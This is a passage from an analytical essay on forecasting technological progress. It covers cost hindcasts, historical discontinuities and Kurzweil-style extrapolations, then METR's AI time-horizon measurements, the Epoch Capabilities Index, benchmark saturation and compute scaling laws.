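These tests cover only technologies that somebody measured. Farmer and Lafond chose their data mainly by availability, and they needed at least seven years of costs to make even one forecast. Hindcasts therefore omit any product that failed after three years or never reached the market, although forecasts made for it at the time would have been among the worst.

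They also started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly over the whole record. The 13 included crude oil, American corn, gas pipelines and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 13 percent a year in their data. This exclusion relies on hindsight. A forecaster in the early years of nuclear power could not have known to exclude it, and experts underestimated its American costs by a factor of about three for decades. The error bands are therefore appropriate for a technology whose costs will turn out to fall, but whether they will fall is part of what a forecaster wants to know.

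The mix of technologies also matters. Of the 53 that remained, 39 are chemicals or metals, and most of those records end early because they come from a 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group. The 1973 oil shock made the raw materials for many plastics and solvents much more expensive, so these records stop just before an event that would have severely tested the forecasts. Farmer and Lafond kept sudden changes of trend in their data, and they report that leaving out various technologies made little difference. That is reassuring about the technologies in their sample, but it doesn't show how accurate the method would be during the kind of shock that most of the records are too early to include.

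Chips may also be an unusual success. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) quotes Moore calling his law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every chipmaker knew that it would fall behind if it left the curve. The industry also used the law as a baseline in its shared plans for research and investment. Magee found many exponential trends that no one had forecast, which shows that progress doesn't require such a target. But when an industry plans around a curve, the curve's accuracy partly reflects how well companies met a goal.

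### Sudden advances in electronic components

A trend that holds over decades can still be nearly useless for predicting the next year. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, examined 1.74 million product records from two distributors of electronic components. They tracked numerical specifications, such as the clock speed of memory chips, and took the best 1 percent of each year's products as the frontier. They counted a substantial advance whenever the frontier rose by more than about 26 percent between one observed year and the next.

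In 29 hand-picked capabilities, 49 of 63 episodes of substantial advance (77.8 percent) lasted a single observed year. When an advance occurred, an average of 79 percent of the improvement over three years came in the first year. The result changed little as the threshold varied between about 12 and 100 percent.

Random timing would produce much the same figure, even though this looks like long stagnation broken by sudden jumps. In a larger set of 204 capabilities, substantial advances occurred in 11 percent of the years studied. If every year had an independent 11 percent chance of an advance, 89 percent of episodes would last one year. M'Hamdi and Jeong acknowledge that they would need to compare their data with models of smooth progress and of rare random events before claiming a mechanism. Their frontier is also defined so that it cannot fall, which creates flat stretches, and gaps in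 the data can make several years of progress look like one year's.

They then tried to predict which years would bring an advance in the 204 capabilities. One model used only four facts about the frontier's past. The other added 20 measures of the market, including the number and market position of manufacturers and the movement of ordinary products. They trained both models on earlier years and tested them on each year from 2005 to 2023.

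Adding the market measures made the forecasts worse in 15 of the 19 years and lowered their score by 0.04 on average. The score is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen year with an advance above one without, so guessing scores 0.5. The larger model was also overconfident. Where it predicted an average chance of 24 percent, advances followed in 11 percent of cases. Even the simpler model scored only 0.54 in 2009 and 0.62 in 2016, two years reported in detail.

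Sood and colleagues had more success with their Step And Wait model, which also used competition. But they compared it with smooth curves, which cannot predict steps, whereas M'Hamdi and Jeong compared their larger model with one that already included the frontier's history. Their data also lacked prices and sales, which might reveal demand for an improvement before the improvement appears. For now, the timing of individual advances is close to unpredictable, as a random walk with drift assumes.

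### Historical discontinuities

Some jumps are far larger than any in the component catalogues. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for events that abruptly exceeded a technology's previous trend, and measured each jump in years of progress at the old rate. For example, if a speed record had been rising by 2 mph a year, stood at 100 mph five years ago and is suddenly 150 mph, it has made 25 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 20 years.

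Of 38 trends, 20 contained a discontinuity, or sudden jump, equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, and 15 contained one equal to at least a century. Many early records are too patchy to establish the earlier trend. Excluding such cases leaves ten events that clearly produced a century or more of progress at once. The table lists seven of them.

| Event | Metric | Years of progress at once |
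|---|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Steamship *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Size of ship | about 400 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
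| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

These numbers overstate how common large jumps are, because AI Impacts deliberately picked trends that seemed likely to contain them. Even so, only 12 of the 38 trends had a large and clear jump. The LessWrong post *a prior for technological discontinuities* estimates that about four of the 50 technologies on a separate list would pass the same test, and that even four may be too high. Particle accelerators and telecommunications, two of the fastest-improving technologies of the last century, had no discontinuity of even ten years in the metrics that AI Impacts checked.

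Several of the jumps happened when a technology crossed a threshold. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains that aeroplanes were already about as fast as ocean liners in 1903, but could not fly far enough to cross the Atlantic. Their speed and range improved for 16 years without affecting the transatlantic record. When their range reached the required distance of about 1,600 miles, they crossed at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Someone who plotted only transatlantic speeds would have been astonished in 1919, but could have anticipated the jump by also plotting the range of aeroplanes. Missiles followed the same pattern, since a ballistic missile has to be extremely fast to reach another continent.

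The choice of metric matters as much here as it did for slow machines. The 1858 telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. Nuclear weapons brought a huge jump in energy per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. The difference in metrics may help explain why the survey found large jumps while Farmer and Lafond found little evidence of extreme errors in their forecasts. They studied unit costs, and a new device that breaks a record by a wide margin is often expensive at first.

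A discontinuity can also mark the start of a faster trend. The record temperature for superconductivity had been rising by 0.4 kelvins a year, and physicists had understood the leading theory to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvins. After they discovered a new class of materials in 1986, the record passed 90 kelvins within about a year, and progress averaged 5.7 kelvins a year. A forecaster who used the theoretical limit as the ceiling of an S-curve would have been further off than one who extended the old trend.

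### Henry Adams's straight line to infinity

Bolder extrapolations project more than the cost of one technology over a decade. In 1904, the American historian Henry Adams proposed a law of acceleration based on how fast coal extraction was doubling. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts that he later applied the law to human thought itself, and in 1909 predicted that the rate of progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

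Philippon's long productivity record partly supports Adams, since productivity grew faster in the twentieth century than in the nineteenth. But American total factor productivity grew by less than 1 percent in 2025.

Ship sizes offer a small-scale test of a growth curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The largest Royal Navy warships grew along a hyperbola that, Grace notes, would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. About a decade before that date, Isambard Kingdom Brunel built the *Great Eastern*, which was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship. It was some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the hyperbola. Its owners apparently never filled its holds and ran it at a loss, and nobody built a larger ship for about forty years. The hyperbola had fit past ship sizes better than an exponential, but it failed where the two forecasts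 differed most.

### Lienhard's five-million-fold decade

Lienhard made a forecast with numbers that later data can check. In his fit, a technology that begins in year $t$ after 1832 has a time constant, in years, of

$$T = 40\,e^{-(t-1832)/35.8}$$

From this Lienhard concluded in 1979 that devices invented at that time should improve by a factor of 5 million every decade.

DNA sequencing is a favourable test of Lienhard's prediction, because chemists developed the first practical methods in the 1970s and its cost fell fastest of the 66 technologies that Farmer and Lafond collected. Its drift of −0.84 a year corresponds to a 4,400-fold fall in cost per decade, a factor about 1,100 times smaller than he predicted. The true drift is uncertain, because the record is very volatile and has only 13 yearly values, but even a drift two standard errors faster would give a factor of about half a million,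 still well below the prediction.

Solar modules and nuclear power, which both began around 1956, provide an earlier test of Lienhard's formula. Under the formula, a technology that began then should improve about 2,900-fold every decade. Solar modules took 57 years, until 2013, to become 2,330 times cheaper, while nuclear electricity became two or three times more expensive. Cost is not exactly what Lienhard meant by quality, and he excluded technologies limited by anything except ingenuity. Safety rules and construction problems could exclude nuclear power on that ground, but there is no obvious reason to exclude solar modules.

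His mistake was to extend a trend in growth rates instead of a trend in performance. Under his formula, the time constant halves every 25 years, and each halving squares the improvement per decade. The formula therefore implies that inventions of 2004 would improve 25-trillion-fold in their first ten years. A small error in the trend of a growth rate throws off a forecast much faster than the same error in an ordinary exponential.

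### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's forecast is harder to test because he accounts for plateaus in advance. Under his law of accelerating returns, each technology follows an S-curve and levels off, and then another takes over. Fisher and Severini report that he expects each S-curve to be steeper than the last. He expects the sequence to culminate in a "Singularity", the fusion of human and artificial intelligence, in the mid-2040s. So far, only his claims about information technology can be tested.

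Kurzweil's broadest claim was that every aspect of information technology grows exponentially. He knew this was wrong for clock speeds, and later made a narrower claim. Rieber quotes him as saying that the "basic measures of price/performance and capacity" of an information technology follow "amazingly precise exponential trajectories". Memory per dollar is one such measure, but its growth slowed. Rieber could not find the sources for Kurzweil's chart of computations per dollar, but found in independent data that this measure continued to grow exponentially.

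Coyle and Hampton's later figures count against Kurzweil's law. The doubling time of computing per dollar lengthened for both CPUs and GPUs, but it should shrink if each S-curve is steeper than the last. Kurzweil could answer that the next technology has not yet taken over. Because the law includes no date for that, longer doubling times can't refute it, but the missing date also makes the law less useful for forecasting any particular decade.

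Fisher and Severini argue that disagreements over such forecasts are mostly about history and philosophy. They point to the computer scientist Vernor Vinge, who wrote in 1983 that a technological singularity was more certain than the technical steps that would lead to it. In 2009, the philosopher Nick Bostrom spelled out the assumptions that current trends would continue indefinitely and that superintelligence was feasible. He thought both were likely but not guaranteed.

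Hindcasts test whether trends continue, but only over a limited period. The longest horizon in Farmer and Lafond's main tests was 20 years, while Adams looked 116 years ahead from 1909 and Kurzweil about 40 years ahead from his 2005 book. Both also moved from a quantity they could count, such as tons of coal or calculations per dollar, to thought or intelligence, for which they had no comparable record. An accurate forecast of what a calculation will cost in 2045 would not establish what people or machines will be able to do with it.

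## Measurements of AI capability over time

AI capability is hard to track over long periods because AI systems quickly outgrow the tests used to measure them. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that scores on an old test and its harder replacement are not comparable, so they cannot be combined into a long trend line.

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, proposed a common scale for easy and hard tests. They measure each task by how long it takes a skilled person, and each AI system by the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate. They found that this length, which they call the 50% time horizon, had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

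### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's estimate has four steps:

1. Software engineers and other specialists attempt each task while METR times them. The length of the task is the geometric mean of their successful times.
2. An AI system with access to software tools attempts the same tasks, usually six times each, and a program scores every attempt as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the length of the task.
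4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which this curve crosses 50 percent.

The curve is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta\log_2 t$$

where $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person $t$ minutes. The ratio $p/(1-p)$ is the odds of success, $\alpha$ measures the system's ability, and $\beta$ sets how fast its odds fall as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$ minutes. The odds at 80 percent are 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is $2^{(\alpha - \ln 4)/\beta}$ minutes.

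OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes on METR's original tasks, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). These values imply that $\beta$ is about 0.56, so each doubling of task length cut GPT-5's odds of success by about 43%. On the same curve, its chance of success is 98% for a one-minute task and 26% for an eight-hour task.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, not to how long a system can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks, and results on individual tasks vary. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand separate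 one-hour problems count as one-hour tasks, because many people could work on them at once.

The human times are less reliable than the formula suggests. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had too few valid human attempts for 29 percent of its 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. The problem is worst for long tasks. When METR introduced a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more (METR, 2026).

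### Doubling times and the ceiling of the suite

The table lists some of the models METR has measured. It combines results from several versions of the task suite, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
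| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

The horizon's doubling time depends heavily on where the trend starts. Kwa and colleagues estimated it at 207 days, which multiplies the horizon by 3.4 a year. With the January 2026 suite, METR found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 since 2023 and 89 since 2024, and the 89-day rate multiplies the horizon by 17 a year. Growth already looked faster on the original suite. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated a doubling time of about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

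In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its use of regularization, a penalty that keeps fitted parameters from becoming extreme. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and those of older models by less (METR, 2026). A 20 percent cut is only a third of a doubling, so it lengthens the 89-day doubling time by a few days.

The shortage of difficult tasks is a bigger problem. METR can estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time only if the model fails often enough on long tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in the suite. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval for the model therefore ran from 5 to 66 hours. The central estimate was twice that of the previous leader, released two months earlier, but Lee points out that this apparent acceleration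 could be a statistical artefact. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR published new measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon, the length of task models can complete, doubles roughly every 110 days.

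### Extending the trend

These results allow a hindcast like those done for solar modules and other technologies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 followed about 49 weeks later. A doubling time of 207 days predicts a horizon of 3.2 hours by then, and a doubling time of 89 days predicts about 15 hours. METR measured about 12 hours, which is much closer to the faster forecast. The slower forecast is also below the confidence interval, which starts at 5 hours.

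However, METR calculated the 89-day rate from models released up to November 2025, so that rate already reflects most of the year the test covers. A fairer test starts from Claude Opus 4.5, the last model in the January table, and covers only the next ten weeks. The 89-day rate then predicts about 9 hours for Opus 4.6, and the 207-day rate predicts about 7. Both are within the interval of 5 to 66 hours, so this result can't show which rate was right.

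GPT-6 Astra provides a longer test because it appeared about 18 months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. By then, a doubling time of 207 days predicts a horizon of 6.4 hours, and one of 89 days predicts 76 hours. If Astra's horizon of a working week is counted as 40 hours, the actual doubling time was about 105 days. The original trend was clearly too slow, and the revised one somewhat too fast. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, but that change would have to have inflated the horizon sixfold for the 207-day forecast to be right.

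### An S-curve with its inflection in 2025

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that METR's data supported a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to the 50% horizons of 15 leading models up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025. On that curve, growth began to slow after an inflection point on 6 June 2025. The curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, which correspond to typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes.

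Much of this advantage comes from measuring errors in minutes. Suppose a curve estimates one model's horizon at 8 minutes when the true horizon is 4, and another's at 180 minutes when the true horizon is 150. The first error is a factor of two and the second only 20 percent, but the squares of the errors are 16 and 900. The curve that best fits the last few models will therefore have the smallest total error, almost regardless of how it fits the others. METR fitted its line to the logarithm of the horizon, where the first error counts about 14 times as much as the second.

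The comparison also favoured the logistic curve because Ge and colleagues fitted it by minimising squared error in minutes, while METR fitted its exponential by minimising a different quantity. An exponential fitted the same way as the logistic curve would have scored better than METR's. The logistic curve also has three adjustable parameters, while the exponential has two. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fair and that they tested the curves only on the data used to fit them.

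They do not give a ceiling for their S-curve, but it must be twice the horizon at the inflection point. On the original suite, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 92 minutes in April 2025, and xAI's Grok 4 had a horizon of 110 minutes in July. A straight line between them gives about 103 minutes at the inflection point on 6 June, so the ceiling is about 206 minutes, or 3.4 hours.

METR tested later models on the revised suite, which gives different time horizons. GPT-5's horizon rose from 137 minutes to 214, a factor of 1.56, and multiplying the ceiling by the same factor raises it to 5.4 hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which METR added to its chart in December 2025, two months before Ge and colleagues' paper, had almost reached that level. Claude Opus 4.6 measured more than twice that ceiling, and a working week is more than seven times as long as the ceiling. One model's ratio gives only a rough conversion,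 but Claude Opus 4.6 would still exceed this particular plateau if the conversion were off by a factor of two.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a model in which a system's horizon depends on the product of two abilities. One is the ability of the basic language model. The other comes from training it to reason in writing before it answers, which OpenAI introduced with o1-preview in September 2024. Each ability follows its own S-curve. While both grow exponentially, the horizon's growth rate is the sum of theirs. When one levels off, the horizon keeps growing at the other's rate, and when both level off, it stops growing.

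Fitted to METR's data, this model puts the inflection point of the basic ability in November 2024 and that of reasoning in June 2026. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. The 3.6-month doubling time reported in November shows no such slowdown, but only a few months of data were recent enough to show one.

The two-part model is a version of the idea that a long exponential is a chain of S-curves. It plateaus only on the assumption that no third source of improvement arrives, and Ge and colleagues say that a new breakthrough would keep growth going. METR objects to logistic curves because small changes in early data can produce very different ceilings. Magee's S-curve for Moore's original data points had the same weakness. Early data therefore can't show where AI's ceiling is, if it has one.

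### Whether equal ratios mean equal progress

The meaning of an exponential trend in horizons depends on its unit. METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a human needs for a task makes the task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption with METR's results for 26 AI systems. To estimate from the data how difficulty rises with human time, they replaced $\log_2 t$ in the formula with a flexible curve that can only stay level or rise.

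The fitted curve was close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat, so a typical 30-minute task was hardly more difficult for AI than a typical 2-minute one. A small improvement could therefore raise a system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours took a much larger improvement. METR's chart shows these two tenfold increases as equal steps. The distortion mainly affects models of the GPT-4 era, which had horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

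Nguyen and Fithian tested their two models on groups of tasks that were not used to fit them. Both models were more accurate than METR's approach on all 12 measures. Nguyen and Fithian also found that repeated attempts at a task provide less information than they seem to. All of a system's attempts at a task had the same result in 83 percent of cases, whereas METR's approach implies about 60 percent if the attempts are independent.

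None of this disproves the exponential trend, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute it. When they estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it into minutes, the estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly after rescaling. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of ability than of task length. The flat stretch also raises a concern about the new, longer tasks, because difficulty may rise unusually slowly or quickly between a day and a week. Finding out which would require testing many tasks of that length.

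Errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people affect the time horizons much more than the doubling time. If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon doubles, but the doubling time stays the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis with more realistic uncertainty about the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version.

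An error that grows with task length would be more serious. ErnestScribbler notes that METR may have given harder tasks to better engineers. If so, the long tasks would take an ordinary engineer longer than METR estimated, and horizons would have grown even faster than its chart shows. The public data aren't enough to tell whether this happened.

### A straight line on the Epoch Capabilities Index

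The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines results from many different benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score for each AI model. It uses item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's ability and the difficulty of questions together. Epoch AI applies the method to AI models instead of people and benchmarks instead of questions. The scores are on an abstract scale that isn't based on how long tasks take people. This makes it possible to combine unrelated tests, but harder to say what one point means.

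The best ECI score has risen at a fairly steady rate since its growth sped up in 2024. Epoch AI estimated the rate at about 15 points a year after April 2024, roughly 90 percent faster than before. Epoch later estimated 14 points a year since late 2024, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

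A straight line on the ECI and an exponential in time horizons can describe the same progress. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports a rule of thumb that 5 ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. If $E$ is a model's score, its horizon is then

$$h = h_0 \cdot 2^{(E - E_0)/5}$$

where $h_0$ is the horizon of a model that scores $E_0$. At 15 points a year, the horizon doubles three times a year, or about every four months. At the rate before 2024, just under 8 points a year, it doubles about every seven and a half months. These figures are close to METR's own doubling times for the two periods. They are not independent evidence, because the rule comes from models that METR had measured, but they show that the two records are consistent.

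Neither curve therefore proves that AI capability itself is growing linearly or exponentially. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) projects from the seven-month doubling time that AI will be over 1,000 times as capable within six years. The calculation is correct for the length of tasks, but by Naam's rule the same progress would add only about 51 points to the ECI. The zero of the ECI scale is arbitrary, so a ratio of two scores has no meaning. A change of pace, such as the one in 2024, does show up on both scales.

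The pace may have changed again since then. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that scores on Anthropic's internal version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This estimate includes unreleased Anthropic models. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the results for public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with no lasting change in pace. Naam adds that part of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors.

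### Why percentage scores level off

Most benchmarks report the percentage of questions that a model answers correctly. Such a score can't exceed 100 percent, so a plot of it must eventually flatten even if the models keep improving. In item-response theory, a model of ability $C$ answers a question of difficulty $D$ correctly with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

where $a$ measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If $C$ rises in a straight line, $p$ follows a logistic curve. The same steady progress can therefore appear as a straight line on the ECI, an exponential in time horizons and an S-curve on a benchmark.

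The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, was about 5 percent when the test appeared in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6 percent in September 2026. Epoch AI corrected the problems between the two results, so the scores are only roughly comparable.

If the score followed a logistic curve between those values, it rose by about 2 points a month at the start, 12 in the middle and 1 at the end, even though ability rose at a constant rate. Someone extrapolating from the first few months would have expected the test to remain useful for years, and someone who saw only the last few would have concluded that progress had nearly stopped. A test with a wider range of difficulty produces a longer and gentler S-curve, but the score still levels off at 100 percent,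 or lower if the answer key contains errors.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. Time horizons have no such upper limit in principle, since a task can be arbitrarily long, but any actual set of tasks limits how long a horizon it can measure. When a benchmark scored by percentage becomes too easy, its scores level off near the top. When METR's suite became too easy, its confidence intervals widened instead, which is easier to overlook on a chart of central estimates.

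### Forecasts that were too slow or too fast

Some careful forecasts have greatly underestimated progress. Researchers using data up to April 2026 forecast the 50% horizon for models working without a chain of thought, the written reasoning they normally produce before answering. They expected it to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Months later, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* put Astra's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. Astra had nearly saturated the tasks, so the plausible range was wider, 8 minutes to an hour, but even the low end was above the forecast for 2028.

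The Forecasting Research Institute collects predictions from AI experts and from people with a strong forecasting record. It reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is also substantially underestimating AI progress.

METR's original forecast also looks too slow. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues predicted that within five years AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow from a working week to a working month (167 hours) in about seven and a half months, some time in 2027. That would be well before the forecast date, at least on the kind of task METR measures.

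Other forecasts overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, assumed that the doubling time would shrink. Commenters on tdo's post pointed out that summer that its curve showed the 80% horizon reaching 4 hours by the end of the year, while GPT-5's was then 25 minutes. The scenario also predicted that AI would solve 85 percent of SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in real software, by the end of August 2025. The best score at that time was about 75 percent.

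The scenario's forecast of time horizons was only slightly off at first. By Naam's reading of METR's chart, Claude Mythos Preview reached an 80% horizon of 4 hours in early 2026, a few months later than forecast. But the forecast curve is superexponential, so the gap widens quickly. Naam reports that the scenario predicted AI would complete tasks that take months by late 2026, while METR's latest 50% horizon is about a week. Greenblatt had also considered a very fast case, with 8-hour horizons by August 2025, and found that progress had fallen well short of it.

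In the handful of forecasts tested so far, over about two years, steady exponentials based on the years before 2024 underestimated AI progress, while curves with a rising growth rate overestimated it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that the field has too few resolved forecasts to show whose methods are reliable.

### Test scores and reliable work

METR's tasks are tidier than real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists differences that include automatic scoring, no need to deal with other people or agents, few limits on resources and little penalty for mistakes. He also objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of people, and concludes that the chart is almost no evidence of whether AI could replace workers. That conclusion is too strong, since a system that fails a tidy task is unlikely to manage an untidy version of it. But METR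 itself has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

In the newest measurements, AI models are still weak at tasks that require judgement. For the November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. Training by trial and error works best when a computer can check the answer, which may explain why models have improved faster at coding and mathematics.

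Data from inside AI companies allow a more direct comparison with real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete its researchers' tasks on their own. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring model training to 25 percent for writing the software that runs the models.

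These figures allow a rough estimate of time horizons on real work. Putting METR's curve through the two success rates for each month, at the midpoint of each range of task lengths on a logarithmic scale, gives these values:

| Horizon on OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| 80% success | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

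The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's tests, but the 80% horizon hardly moved. The agents improved most on long tasks that they had usually failed and less on short ones, which flattened the curve of success rate against task length. There are only two data points per month, and the 80% values lie far outside the range of the data. OpenAI also warns that researchers may have given agents different tasks as the agents improved.

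Naam reached a similar figure with more of OpenAI's data. He put the 80% horizon at an adjusted 16 minutes for OpenAI and about 9 minutes for Google. Estimates that convert ECI scores into METR's horizons are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Part of this gap comes from different human baselines. METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam says an expert who knows the work can be up to ten times as fast, so the difference in baselines could explain at most a factor of ten.

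Another approach is to measure cost. METR's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an AI agent and a human researcher achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better buy only below that budget. METR tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which people spend an estimated 2,500 dollars on each 1 percent gain in speed. The horizons ranged from zero to 3,300 dollars, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Only the two newest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made real gains, of about 1 and 1.5 percent.

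A 33-fold gap between tests and real work amounts to about five doublings. If the 80% horizon on real work doubled every 3.6 months, METR's latest pace for tests, it would reach the current test level in 18 months. But OpenAI's figures imply that it grew by less than a third between March and October 2026.

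## The growth of compute, spending and algorithms behind AI

Chips improved at a steady percentage rate only because research effort on them rose 18-fold, and AI's capability gains also depend on growing inputs. Developers have multiplied the computation they use to train models (training compute), the money they spend on chips and data centres, and the efficiency of their algorithms. If any of these inputs stops growing, growth in time horizons and Epoch Capabilities Index scores could slow.

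### The scaling law

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power law when models get larger and train for longer. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) expressed it as

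$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the irreducible loss, which remains because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the errors due to a finite model and finite data. Training takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations. If developers divide a compute budget $C$ between model size and data in the best way, the formula reduces to

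$$L = L_0 + aC^{-b}$$

where $L_0$ is again the irreducible loss. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, estimated $b$ at about 0.1, twice Kaplan's value. The table uses that exponent and an irreducible loss of 1.9, the value in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). It starts from a model whose loss is 1 above that minimum.

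| Compute | Loss | Gain from the last tenfold increase | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.90 | – | 5.5% |
| 10 | 2.69 | 0.21 | 6.8% |
| 100 | 2.53 | 0.16 | 8.0% |
| 1,000 | 2.40 | 0.13 | 9.1% |
| 10,000 | 2.30 | 0.10 | 10.0% |

With a scaling exponent $b$ of 0.1, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 21 percent of the remaining reducible loss, so the absolute gain keeps shrinking. Halving the reducible loss takes $2^{1/b}$ times the compute, which is about 1,000 times when $b$ is 0.1 and about 90 times when it is 0.154, the exponent that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to Hoffmann's paper.

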